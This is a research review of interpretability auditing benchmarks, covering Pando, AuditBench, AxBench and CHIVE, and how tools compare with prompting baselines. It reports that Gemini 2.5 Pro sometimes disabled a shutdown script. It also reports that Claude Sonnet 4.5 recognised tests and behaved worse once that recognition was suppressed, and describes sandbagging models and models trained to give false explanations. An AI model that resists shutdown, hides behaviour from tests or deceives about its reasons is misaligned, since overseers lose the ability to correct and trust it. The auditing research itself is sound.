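Tools that describe activations in words have a similar problem, because the describing model could answer from the input text alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by giving the describing model the input text and the question without the activations. On some tasks the activations seemed to add nothing, so a correct answer on those tasks is not evidence that the tool read anything from the target model.

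Researchers can reduce the doubt by testing more prompting methods, but someone might still think of a better prompt. For Pando, a benchmark from April 2026, Zhong and colleagues trained the target models themselves so they could control how much each model would reveal when asked.

### Models with and without honest explanations

Each Pando model makes a yes-or-no decision from ten labelled facts, called fields. Depending on the scenario, it decides whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a safety policy. Five fields have two possible values, such as Toyota or BMW for a car, and the other five are numbers, such as the car's price.

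The hidden rule is a decision tree, which tests fields one after another to reach an answer. A tree of depth 1 tests one field, such as whether the car is used, and a tree of depth 4 tests four. The researchers generated trees of depth 1 to 4 at random and trained a separate copy of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 100,000 examples of each. They kept only the models that followed their rule in more than 95% of validation cases. Putting the rule in the model's prompt would have been simpler, but a tool could then have succeeded by recovering the prompt.

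The models fall into three groups. The faithful group learned to answer and then give the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". The no-explanation group learned only to answer yes or no. The unfaithful group learned to give the correct answer and then a false reason, which the researchers took from a second random tree that shared no fields with the first. There are 720 models in all, 20 for each combination of group, scenario and depth.

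### One trial, from ten cars to a rule

In each trial, the investigator, GPT-5.1, receives ten inputs with the model's decisions and one tool's output on those inputs, then writes a rule in plain English. GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 more inputs, and the score is the share of its predictions that match the model's decisions. The baseline investigator receives only the ten examples. The prompting method prefills the model's response with "yes, because" or "no, because".

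Zhong and colleagues print one trial in which the model judges cars by their fuel economy. The investigator was a later version that combined several sources of evidence but followed the same steps. The model said yes to the four cars that got 25, 27, 29 and 30 miles per gallon, and no to the other six, which got between 35 and 59. A white-box tool had scored how much each field affected the decisions, and fuel economy had the highest average score, 20.7, followed by horsepower at 9.8. GPT-5.1 wrote that the answer is yes if and only if the car gets 32 miles per gallon or less. Predictions from this rule were right for 97% of the unseen cars. The few errors probably came from the threshold, since the ten examples show only that it lies between 30 and 35.

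GPT-5.1 also saw a line presented as the model's own reasoning, "no, because the mpg is 35". This was weaker evidence than it appeared, because the investigator's code wrote the highest-scoring field into the start of the line whenever that field scored far above the others. The model probably had to supply only the number.

The ten examples would have been enough without the tool. An irrelevant field will rarely separate four "yes" cars from six "no" cars perfectly, and the chance that any of the nine irrelevant fields does so is about 5% (own calculation). An investigator that checked every field would therefore nearly always find the one-field rule without access to the model's internals. GPT-5.1 scored 94.4% on these rules with examples alone, which left little for any tool to add. A tool could add more on harder rules. A tree of depth 4 has 16 endpoints, and ten examples can reach at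 most ten of them, so many different rules will fit the examples equally well.

### Gradient attribution and relevance patching

The scores for fuel economy and horsepower came from relevance patching (RelP), a variant of gradient attribution. Both methods estimate how much each part of the input affects the model's answer. Before it chooses a word, the model gives every possible word a score called a logit. For an input *x*, the model's leaning towards yes is

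Δ(*x*) = logit("yes") − logit("no")

The model represents each input token *t* as a list of numbers *e*ₜ. Gradient attribution computes how fast Δ would change if these numbers changed slightly, and takes the length of the result:

*s*ₜ(*x*) = ‖∂Δ(*x*) ÷ ∂*e*ₜ‖₂

A field's importance is the sum of its tokens' scores. If the model doesn't use colour, changing the colour tokens should barely alter Δ, and colour will score low.

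An ordinary gradient measures the effect of very small changes, so it can mislead where a model responds abruptly or not at all. RelP instead uses special rules to pass relevance back through the network. Single RelP readings are still unreliable. RelP ranked fuel economy first for the cars the model rejected, but for the accepted car with 30 miles per gallon it ranked price, horsepower and year above fuel economy.

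### How much a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on the value of any white-box tool. Let *D* be the labelled examples, *V* the explanation that prompting draws from the model, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. Acc\*(*D*, *V*) is the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve from the examples, the explanation and the new input. Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) is the best accuracy with the tool's output as well. Then

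0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The term *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision, on average, for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. It is measured in nats, and learning the result of a fair coin toss gives about 0.69 nats.

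The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore the tool. For the right-hand inequality, an ideal predictor always chooses the likelier answer, so its accuracy cannot rise by more than the average size of the change in the probability it assigns to "yes" when it receives the tool's output. Pinsker's inequality limits the size of each change by the amount of information the output provides, and averaging over all cases gives the bound.

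A tool that supplies 0.01 nats could raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √0.005, or about 7 percentage points. That limit is high for so little information, about 1.4% of the information in a coin toss. A 20-point gain requires at least 0.08 nats (own calculations).

A predictor can come close to the bound only if it was nearly undecided before seeing the tool's output. Suppose it was 90% sure of "yes", and the output moves it to 80% or 100% equally often. The tool has supplied 0.075 nats of information, and the bound allows a gain of 19 percentage points, but the actual gain is zero because the predictor answers "yes" either way (own calculation). The bound therefore shows that a tool with little new information cannot help an ideal predictor much, but it doesn't guarantee that a tool with plenty will help.

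Nobody knows the mutual information for a real tool, so the bound is mainly useful for designing experiments. If a model's explanation is already enough to predict its decisions with certainty, reading its internals can't make an ideal predictor more accurate. Experimenters looking for new information should therefore vary the explanation and hold the examples fixed, as Pando does.

GPT-5.1 is not an ideal predictor, so it can benefit from a tool that adds no information. For example, a program could list every one-field rule that fits the ten examples. An ideal predictor would learn nothing from this list, but the list could help GPT-5.1 avoid a mistake.

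Pando includes a method that tests how much can be gained by using the examples better. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and has the rest vote on each new input. It doesn't use the model's internals, but it assumes that the rule is a tree. On the no-explanation models it scored 77.1%, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.1 with the same examples. A tool that raises GPT-5.1's score by two points may therefore only be compensating for GPT-5.1's weakness at inferring rules from examples.

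### Which tools beat the examples

The table shows each method's average percentage accuracy on unseen inputs across the 240 models in each group. Always guessing the same answer would score about 50%.

| What the investigator used | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
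| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Examples and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Tree voting, no language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The results on the faithful models show the elicitation confounder. RelP beat the ten examples by 6.4 points on these models, its largest lead in any group. This would have looked like a clear win for interpretability if the ten examples had been the only baseline, but asking the models for their reasons beat the examples by 8.8 points.

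When the models had learned to give false reasons, asking for them lowered the score by about two points. The investigator's rules named the decoy fields more often than expected by chance (21.8% against 15.2%). The drop was probably small because GPT-5.1 could check each reason against the examples. RelP still gained 3.7 points, and its rules showed no significant bias towards the decoys.

RelP's 4.7-point lead on the no-explanation models is the best evidence of information that prompting could not reach. Even on these models, the stated reasons added 1.4 points. *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods* reports that the models sometimes gave useful reasons without being trained to.

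SAEs and circuit tracing, which maps how features inside the model influence one another and the answer, gave no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues tried five ways of selecting SAE features, and all scored within about two points of one another. The circuit-tracing result may be partly due to format, because the graphs were so large that the researchers had to cut them to about 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's limit.

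Each average has a 90% confidence interval extending roughly two points either side, and some intervals overlap. But every method used the same models and the same ten inputs, so the differences between methods are more certain than they appear from the separate intervals. RelP also beat the examples-only baseline in every group and, on the no-explanation models, in every scenario.

The comparison with tree voting is less favourable. RelP beat it by 2.6 points on the no-explanation models and 3.1 on the faithful ones, but by only 0.2 on the unfaithful ones. Plain gradient attribution did slightly worse than tree voting in two of the three groups. Judging by accuracy alone, much of the gain from gradients could have come from better reasoning about the examples.

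A second measure, the F1 score, gives clearer evidence of new information. It combines the share of fields mentioned in a guessed rule that were correct with the share of correct fields that the rule mentioned. On the no-explanation models, RelP scored 78.4%, tree voting 68.0% and GPT-5.1 with examples alone 61.6%. RelP therefore revealed relevant fields that the examples did not.

The investigator could not always make correct predictions from this, because it also needed to know the thresholds and how the tests were combined. At depth 4, RelP raised the F1 score by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6 points.

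To test whether better presentation would help the weaker tools, the researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spend about 25 hours improving the investigator. It wrote 78 versions at a cost of about $600. Adding SAE features, attention weights and other internal readings never improved the score. The best version combined RelP with stated reasons and scored 82.7% on the car models, 2.0 points above RelP alone. Its lead was smaller on the other scenarios and on the unfaithful models.

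Several of the improvements came from better use of the ten examples. One change listed simple rules that fit the examples, another made GPT-5.1 check its rule against every example, and a third told it to start with one or two fields. An ideal predictor would have needed none of these changes. The small tests used in the search were also noisy, as the same code scored 83.5% in one run on four models and 77.3% in another.

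### What the input is about and what drives the decision

Zhong and colleagues next investigated why most of the white-box tools failed. For 80 car models, they calculated a score for each two-valued field on each input. For the gradient methods, the score was the field's importance; for the logit lens, the model's internal score for the field's name; and for SAEs, the total activity of features whose labels mention the field. They then measured how much of the variation in each method's scores depended on which field was scored, its value, and whether the hidden rule used it.

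For RelP, whether the rule used a field explained 55.5% of the variation, and the field's identity explained 3.4%. For plain gradients, the figures were 19.0% and 5.3%. The logit lens showed the opposite pattern, with the field's identity explaining 46.8% of the variation and use in the rule adding 2.3%. Its readings varied mostly with the words and barely depended on whether the model used them. For SAE features ranked by how unusual their activity was, the field's identity explained 32.9% and use in the rule 0.2%.

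For example, one model buys a car only if it is used. For a used white BMW, the SAE tool returned features for the BMW brand, car models, vehicle safety and the condition of items. The condition feature concerns the right field, but it would probably have been just as active in a model that ignored condition, because the input mentions it. RelP ranked condition first with a score of 7.85, followed by price with 6.82. Across all ten fields, a field that the rule used outscored one that it did not use about 90% of the time with RelP and about half the time, no better than chance, with SAEs.

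The analysis sets a stricter test for SAEs than for gradients, because it counts an SAE feature only if its label names the field. One SAE method selected features by their effect on the answer, and their labels almost never mentioned cars. The method's low score may reflect poor labels as well as uninformative features. Poor labels would still limit SAEs as an auditing tool, because an investigator also works from the labels.

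The SAEs and the circuit tracer were also trained on the original Gemma, not on the fine-tuned copies. Pando's developers did not retrain them, mainly because of the cost but also because they worried that an SAE trained on the decision data would leak further examples to the investigator. The same concern applies to the SAE in the 2025 game.

### Damaged models and rules simpler than they look

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 of the no-explanation car models and found side effects of the training. The models' chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original Gemma's. On school mathematics questions, a language model could tell their written reasoning from Gemma's about 77% of the time (chance would be 50%). Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 with the same rules using DPO, the method the Llama replication used, and recovered much of the loss.

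After retraining, the logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most general ability. One of these models followed a rule that depended mainly on the brand. Before retraining, the logit lens led the investigator to a rule based only on price in four of five runs, with 56% accuracy. Afterward, four of five runs produced a rule that included the brand, with 74% to 77% accuracy. Some of the logit lens's failure in Pando may therefore be due to damaged models. But Wang and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and their analysis shows which models improved without showing that the logit lens beat the examples-only baseline overall. They found no reliable link between regained ability and improvement for SAEs.

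Zhong and colleagues tried to protect the models from damage by mixing general text into the training data, and found that the tools still did no better. Damage could still explain this result, because the mixed models that Wang and colleagues tested had even worse chat quality than models trained without the mixing.

Many of the rules are also simpler than their depth implies. Zhong and colleagues intended a tree of depth 2 to depend on two fields, but they assigned the answers at random, so both branches of a test can lead to the same answer, which makes the test irrelevant. Half of the 20 depth-2 rules that Wang and colleagues examined reduce to a single field. On one depth-3 rule that depended only on the car's condition, all nine of the methods they ran, including a simple comparison with the most similar example, predicted every decision correctly. This doesn't favour any tool, since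 they all worked on the same rules, but easy rules make differences between the tools harder to detect.

Results for a single model are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP investigator five times on one depth-3 model, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Averaging over 240 models removes most of this noise.

### How far the results carry over

Zhong and colleagues argue that Pando is a favourable test, so tools that fail on it are unlikely to succeed in real audits. In a recap, the developer also trusts the negative results more than the positive ones. Each field has its own words in the input, so a gradient can point to it directly. In a real model, the cause of a decision may be spread over a whole conversation or may not appear in the text at all. The targets are also small, at about 2 billion parameters, and a larger model might represent its decisions differently.

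The argument is weaker for SAEs. In Pando, the investigator is given the ten fields that could matter, so naming a subject is of little use. In AuditBench, the investigator had to find the subject, and SAE features sometimes helped. A tool that shows what a model's activations are about can help there even if it can't identify what drives a decision. Pando's results are good evidence that SAEs do not show how a small model weighs known facts, but much weaker evidence about their use in finding an unknown topic.

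RelP's advantage may also depend on the investigator being unable to choose its queries. A gradient estimates how the model would respond if the input were slightly different. An auditor who could query the model freely could learn much the same thing without access to the internals, by changing one field at a time and observing the answer. Claude Code proposed doing this, but the researchers told it that the rules forbade it. RelP's lead was about 10 points when the investigator had only three examples and shrank as the number grew, as one would expect if the gradients were partly making up for missing queries. Zhong and colleagues name choosing the queries as a natural next step, and expect it to matter most for the deeper rules, where random inputs often miss the informative branches.

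## Which baselines a fair game must include

On Pando, relevance patching beat the ten examples in every group of models, but on the models that explained themselves honestly it did worse than asking for their reasons. How good a tool looks depends on the comparison, so an auditing game needs a separate arm for each one. An arm is a set of runs in which the investigator has one fixed combination of tools. Each missing arm can lead researchers to a particular wrong conclusion, and no single baseline prevents all of them.

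### The arms and the mistakes they prevent

In the simplest baseline, the investigator gets its instructions but no access to the target, so it has to guess. This matters when the win rule allows ten guesses, because anyone who follows AI safety would put flattery and excessive agreement on a list of ten. Without this baseline, researchers would credit these wins to the investigator's tool. Sheshadri and colleagues did not include it in AuditBench's main comparison, and they have since published all 14 behaviours. An investigator that had learned the list in training could name ten of them at random and win about 71% of the time (own calculation), whereas the best tool scored 58.0%. Haiku 4.5 is older than the benchmark, so memorisation cannot explain the published results, but anyone who reruns AuditBench with a newer model should check for it.

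*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a different kind of test, shows how well a method can do without access to the model. It compared ways of detecting whether a passage expresses a given concept. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that only counted the words in each passage scored 0.914, while SAE features read from a model's activations scored 0.695. The word counter learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, which the SAEs did not have. Language models had also written the passages, and a word counter can exploit their habits of vocabulary. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a method uses information from the model's internals.

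Plain chat is the usual baseline. Without it, a tool gets credit for finding behaviours that any user would notice in conversation. But plain chat doesn't rule out the elicitation confounder, so a game also needs an arm with scaffolded prompting. On AuditBench's easiest targets, for example, a comparison with chat alone would have wrongly suggested that auditors need access to the model's activations.

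When training data are available, one arm should have semantic search over them. Without this baseline, a tool could appear to have revealed something about the model when it only led the investigator to the planted documents. The search must cover all the data used to train the tool, even data the investigator would not otherwise see, because the tool may pass on their contents.

In another arm, the investigator gets a list of SAE features in the usual format, but from a model with a different planted behaviour. If the investigator wins as often with this list as with the right one, the target's activations did not help it. Any gain from the tool may have come from reading a varied list of topics, or from advice in the tool's instructions. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones and found that the partly random SAEs' features were almost as interpretable. On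 artificial data with known features, they found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true ones. A game could also use a partly random SAE as a control, since it would produce readable labels from the right model without having learned the right directions.

Wrong output can also mislead auditors, as Petri's summaries did when they drew AuditBench's investigators towards irrelevant ideas. Suppose auditors win 35% of games with plain chat, 35% with the real features and 25% with the shuffled ones (invented figures). The ten-point gap between real and shuffled features would show that the real ones carry information about the target, but auditors would gain nothing from the tool. A fair game therefore needs a plain chat arm as well as a shuffled one.

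The remaining arm has every tool except the one under test. Without this arm, researchers might recommend a tool to well-equipped auditors because it helped poorly equipped ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a similar test on classification, comparing ensembles that included SAE-based classifiers with ensembles of simple baselines. SAEs occasionally won on individual datasets, but the ensembles that included them did not consistently do better.

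### A crossed design

Researchers can answer several of these questions at once by comparing investigators who have neither of two tools, either one alone, or both. All of the investigators can chat with the target. The win rates below are invented.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without SAE | 5% | 42% |
| With SAE | 40% | 45% |

The SAE's uplift is 35 points over using nothing and 3 points over searching the training data. The 35-point figure matters to an outside auditor who could get the SAE but not the training data, and the 3-point figure matters to a developer who can already search that data.

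The combined rate of 45% also shows that the tools overlap. If the SAE and search found the behaviour independently of each other and of chat, an investigator with both would win about 63% of the time (own calculation). The two must therefore mostly succeed on the same runs, as one would expect if both led to the same documents.

A game with only some of these cells would be misleading. If researchers add one tool at a time to chat, both tools look essential. If they remove one at a time from the full set, both look dispensable, because the win rate falls by 3 points without the SAE and 5 without search. But removing both lowers the win rate by 40 points. The same may have been true of the July 2025 agents, since Boyer noted that either search or an interpretability tool seemed necessary.

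By the usual approximation, detecting the large uplift, from 5% to 40%, takes about 20 runs per cell, while detecting the small one, from 42% to 45%, takes about 4,300. With 80 runs per cell, the 95% confidence interval around the 3-point uplift would run from about −12 to +18 points (own calculations). A researcher could then correctly report that the SAE added nothing statistically significant to search, even though it might add a useful amount.

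Testing every combination of tools takes many more runs as tools are added. Five tools have 32 possible combinations, which at 80 runs each would take 2,560 runs for one target. A smaller design tests no tools, each tool alone, all five together, and all five minus each in turn, for a total of 12 arms and 960 runs (own calculations). AuditBench covers only the first part of this design, since none of its 13 sets combines the tools.

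### Matching the arms

The arms must also be alike in everything except the tool. Access is the easiest thing to match. Zhong and colleagues computed every tool's output in Pando on the same ten inputs, so no tool could gain by examining more of the model's behaviour. In a game with free conversation, the equivalent is to give every arm the same facts about the target and the same right to question it.

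Investigators with equal token allowances can still use different amounts of computation. AuditBench's limit of 25,000 tokens did not count tool outputs. If each input and its answer totaled 250 tokens, a single call to a scaffolded tool with 100 inputs would process as much text as the investigator could write in the whole audit (own calculation). Some of the gain from scaffolding may therefore come from extra computation. A second chat arm with the same total computation as the scaffolded arm, or several independent chat investigators who pool their guesses, would show how much.

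Money is a better common measure because it also covers computation on the target, helper models and the cost of building the tool. Prompting costs almost nothing to set up, but somebody has to train an SAE before the first audit. If training costs *F* and the SAE saves *s* per audit compared with prompting, it recovers its training cost after *F* ÷ *s* audits of the same model. A developer who audits one model many times may reach that point, but an outsider who audits it once probably won't, unless somebody has already published an SAE for it. Researchers can report the setup cost separately so that readers can divide it by the number of audits they expect to do.

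Using the same investigator in every arm does not ensure equal skill with each method. Language models have read a great deal about questioning chatbots and comparatively little about interpreting feature lists, so a model investigator may still be better at prompting. Human teams have the opposite problem if all the interpretability researchers are on the team with interpretability tools. Randomly assigning people to teams helps, and a practice game with each tool helps both human and model investigators.

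Zhong and colleagues gave every tool the same instructions so that none would benefit from a better prompt. This stops researchers from favouring one method, but the shared instructions may suit some tools better than others. Wu and colleagues instead tuned each method separately, which gives every method a chance to perform at its best but makes the result depend on how much effort the researchers put into tuning.

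Testing more versions of a method also gives it more chances to score well by luck. The main Pando results show the best version from each family of methods, and SAEs had five ways of selecting features. If all five were equally good and their errors independent, picking the best would raise the SAE score by about 1.4 points (own calculation). The real effect is probably smaller because the versions shared the same models and inputs. This bias would have favoured SAEs, which still did no better than the examples.

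### Tuning effort and the AxBench dispute

AxBench's other task is steering, which means making a model include a concept in its answers. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the published labels of Google's SAEs for its Gemma models. For each concept, a language model rated from 0 to 2 how well the answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894. LoRA, which trains a small set of weight changes, scored 0.615, and steering with the matching SAE feature scored 0.165.

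Wu and colleagues thought that poor labels were partly to blame. Language models had written the labels, which often described particular words instead of the broader idea. When the researchers chose features using labelled examples instead, the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, made a more thorough attempt. They ran a Gemma model on posts from Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts by subject, and matched each SAE feature to a tag whose posts activated it. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. For each feature, they chose the steering strength from 20 settings. On several forums, the SAEs scored about the same as LoRA in AxBench, but still lower than prompting.

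This is good evidence that weak labels had held SAEs back. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with randomly chosen features and their published labels, they got results close to those of Wu and colleagues, so a more lenient setup doesn't explain the improvement. They also tuned their method on one layer of the model and tested it on another.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker because the LoRA scores came from the original concepts. Prompting scored better on the new tags, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too. Selecting the best 50 matches also favours concepts that the SAE represents well. A researcher can choose those concepts to demonstrate steering, but an auditor has to find whatever the red team planted.

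Extra effort on the baselines can shift the result the other way. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers as the ensemble study, describes several early gains for SAEs that disappeared once the team looked hard for a strong baseline. The researchers had wanted SAEs to win, so bias against the method probably doesn't explain the change.

The result of a game can therefore depend on whose tool received the last month of work. One remedy is to fix each arm's tuning budget in advance, in hours and money, and have people who believe in each method prepare it. Tuning and the game should use different sets of models. AuditBench's researchers reserved 12 models for developing tools, but their overall averages include those models.

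### Whether interpretability has to beat the cheapest method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has argued for a demanding standard. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing whether SAEs help recognise harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). They compared SAE features with a linear probe, the same kind of simple classifier that the sandbagging blue team used. The probe was almost perfect on unfamiliar data, with an AUROC above 0.99, and the SAE classifiers did worse, although the researchers had expected a classifier built on a few meaningful features to cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

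The team then trained its SAEs further on chat conversations, in case the original training data had put them at a disadvantage. This improved the results but did not close the gap. The SAE features did help the team notice that only the harmless examples contained questions, which a classifier could have exploited without learning anything about harm. The researchers acknowledged that simpler methods might have found this too. The team gave lower priority to research on SAEs themselves, partly because of these results and partly because other groups had reported similar ones.

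In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and reading a model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. One example is an investigation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need access to its internals.

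The same post describes SAEs as powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, and auditing games as a good way to test SAEs. But once researchers know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose. On this view, a game should test whether SAEs beat the best simple method, and a draw counts against SAEs because they take more resources.

Marks accepted that many simple baselines had done better than expected, but disagreed about where interpretability should be useful. In his view, most of its value lies in "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". For example, a model might give the answer people think is correct rather than the one it thinks is correct. If the two answers always match in the available data, no classifier trained on those data can learn to tell them apart, but a researcher might find separate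 features for them inside the model and switch one off.

Marks and his colleagues had done something like this with a classifier that read biographies and wrongly relied on gender. They removed the gender features without data that separated gender from the intended cue. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks conceded that this made the demonstration less convincing. A commenter asked whether the problem would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating the missing data as into interpretability. The argument depends heavily on the answer, which no auditing game has yet tested.

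A case from Anthropic is better evidence that simpler methods can fail. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The tests depended on the model not recognising them, so rerunning them would not have revealed the problem.

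The 8% figure assumes that the subtraction changed only what the model believed about its situation. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to a model, and damage could also produce bad behaviour. The case also doesn't support SAEs in particular, since they did not beat the simpler steering method. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used the case to argue for judging interpretability by objective tasks connected to concrete safety goals.

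*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, objects to comparing interpretability with black-box methods at all. It argues that interpretability has overhead that black-box methods avoid, so the comparison selects for whatever beats the baseline rather than what produces understanding. This may be a fair complaint about how to fund research, but an auditing game measures whether investigators find the planted behaviour, and a tool that gives a deeper understanding of the model should eventually help them find it.

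DeepMind's researchers and Marks could accept the same crossed experiment but focus on different conditions in it. A developer who has the training data and a model that talks freely should want the comparison with the best simple method. An outside auditor whose target hides its behaviour well should care more about the conditions without search, and about targets on which prompting fails. AuditBench's hardest targets are of this kind, and neither interpretability tools nor simpler ones helped much on them, though gradients did help on the Pando models that gave no honest reasons.

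If researchers judge white-box tools only on targets where simpler methods fail, they have to choose those targets without relying on the results they are comparing. Suppose chat has a true success rate of 20% on each of 14 behaviours, and researchers run it 16 times on each. By chance, it would win at most once on about two of them (own calculation). If researchers then tested a tool only on those two, it would seem to help even if it added nothing to chat, because it would still win about three runs in 16 on average. They can avoid this by choosing targets according to how the red team trained them, or by running chat again on the chosen targets and comparing the tool only with the new runs.

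## Whether auditing games can measure progress in interpretability

A fair game can show that a tool helped investigators on one set of targets. To measure progress, researchers would also have to compare scores from different years and treat higher scores as evidence that interpretability had improved. This requires a test whose answers the organisers know in advance, so that the result is not in dispute. Researchers must be able to repeat it often enough to tell a gain from luck. It must leave room for improvement, because a test that all tools pass, or all tools fail, cannot rank them. Developers must not be able to raise their scores by practising on the test itself. High scores must also predict that a tool will be useful on real models, whose faults nobody planted.

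### Answers, repetition and room for improvement

The organisers of an auditing game know only about the fault they planted, and the model may have others. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks from the AuditBench targets, so an investigator could report a genuine fault and still lose. Benign models can have unplanted faults too. In the sandbagging game, some of the public models that the red team started from may already have performed below their ability for ordinary reasons. Training would then raise a harmless model's score, and the referee would count the blue team's suspicion as a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team would probably have done better if every benign model had first been trained to its full performance. Organisers could reduce the problem by also auditing the unmodified model and discounting faults found in both versions.

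Agent-run games can be repeated often enough to compare tools statistically. AuditBench's 896 runs per set of tools give each average a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a difference of 4 or 5 points between two sets is unlikely to be due to chance on those 56 models (own calculation). Human games cannot be repeated nearly as often, and Taylor and colleagues see their present value as qualitative, because they show how methods fail. But Taylor and colleagues also judge that people are still better than agents at detecting sandbagging. Agent-run games therefore measure how much a tool helps an investigator that a careful developer would not yet rely on alone.

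AuditBench's average scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but they combine targets of very different difficulty. The best tool already finds most behaviours in the easiest targets, and no tool clearly beat plain chat on the hardest, so the benchmark could not be used to distinguish a slightly better tool from a slightly worse one at either extreme. Measuring progress requires targets of intermediate difficulty, and will require harder ones as the investigators improve.

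### Tuning on the test

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on six of the 14 behaviours. The other eight behaviours account for 32 of the 56 models (own calculation), and scores on those 32 alone would be a cleaner measure than the published averages. This advantage weakens with time because the researchers have released the models, the training data and the investigator. A later team could unintentionally tune a tool on all 56 models by using the benchmark to decide which version to keep.

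The usual remedy is to hold some targets back or replace them regularly. Replacing them is laborious in an auditing game because each new behaviour needs its own training data, a training run, and checks that the model shows the behaviour and conceals it. Measures of how natural the targets are could help to choose among them, but Wang and colleagues warn that developers could over-optimise those measures too.

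### Whether scores carry over to real models

Models with planted faults may be easier or harder to audit than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that arose over the course of training might be spread more widely. On the other hand, Taylor and colleagues trained one of their sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so it may have had no clear representation that it was underperforming. A model that had reasoned its way to underperforming deliberately might be easier to catch with a white-box tool. So we can't correct for the difference by lowering every game's score by a fixed amount.

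Results also depend on how the red team plants a behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) varied the training while keeping the quirks the same. It found large differences between the most and least interpretable versions in most cases, and less success overall than earlier work had suggested.

The most direct test on behaviours that nobody planted is CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which Karvonen and colleagues released in August 2026. CHIVE is an automated pipeline that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and investigates its causes. It samples 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags behaviours that seem odd. An investigator agent then runs 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each experiment,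 it edits the prompt and samples another 30 responses, and a separate model counts how many show the behaviour.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a function in a piece of animation code. The function multiplies a random number by its first parameter, rounds down and adds the second, so with the values 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma said the range was 2 to 9. The programmer had named the parameters "max" and "min", and when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters didn't change what the code did, so the names caused the mistake.

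### How CHIVE scores a tool

Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard the claims in between, which reduces labelling errors. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, a measured change has a standard error of up to 13 points (own calculation), so an edit with a measured change of 32 points could easily have a true effect below 30. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator thought each one worth testing.

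The researchers also removed claims with vague causes, claims that failed to reproduce when another agent carried out the edit, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this cut the number of claims from 4,433 to 1,294. The tools gave no uplift on the full set either, so the filters do not explain the results.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then receives the transcript and one claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition, it has only the transcript and the claim. In the other conditions, it can also call one tool up to five times to read the target's activations on that transcript. The score is the AUROC for telling true claims from false ones. Karvonen and colleagues chose activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and SAEs because each had succeeded in earlier audits, although SAEs had given little benefit on AuditBench.

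None of them helped. The table shows the AUROC for each predictor on the Gemma claims.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

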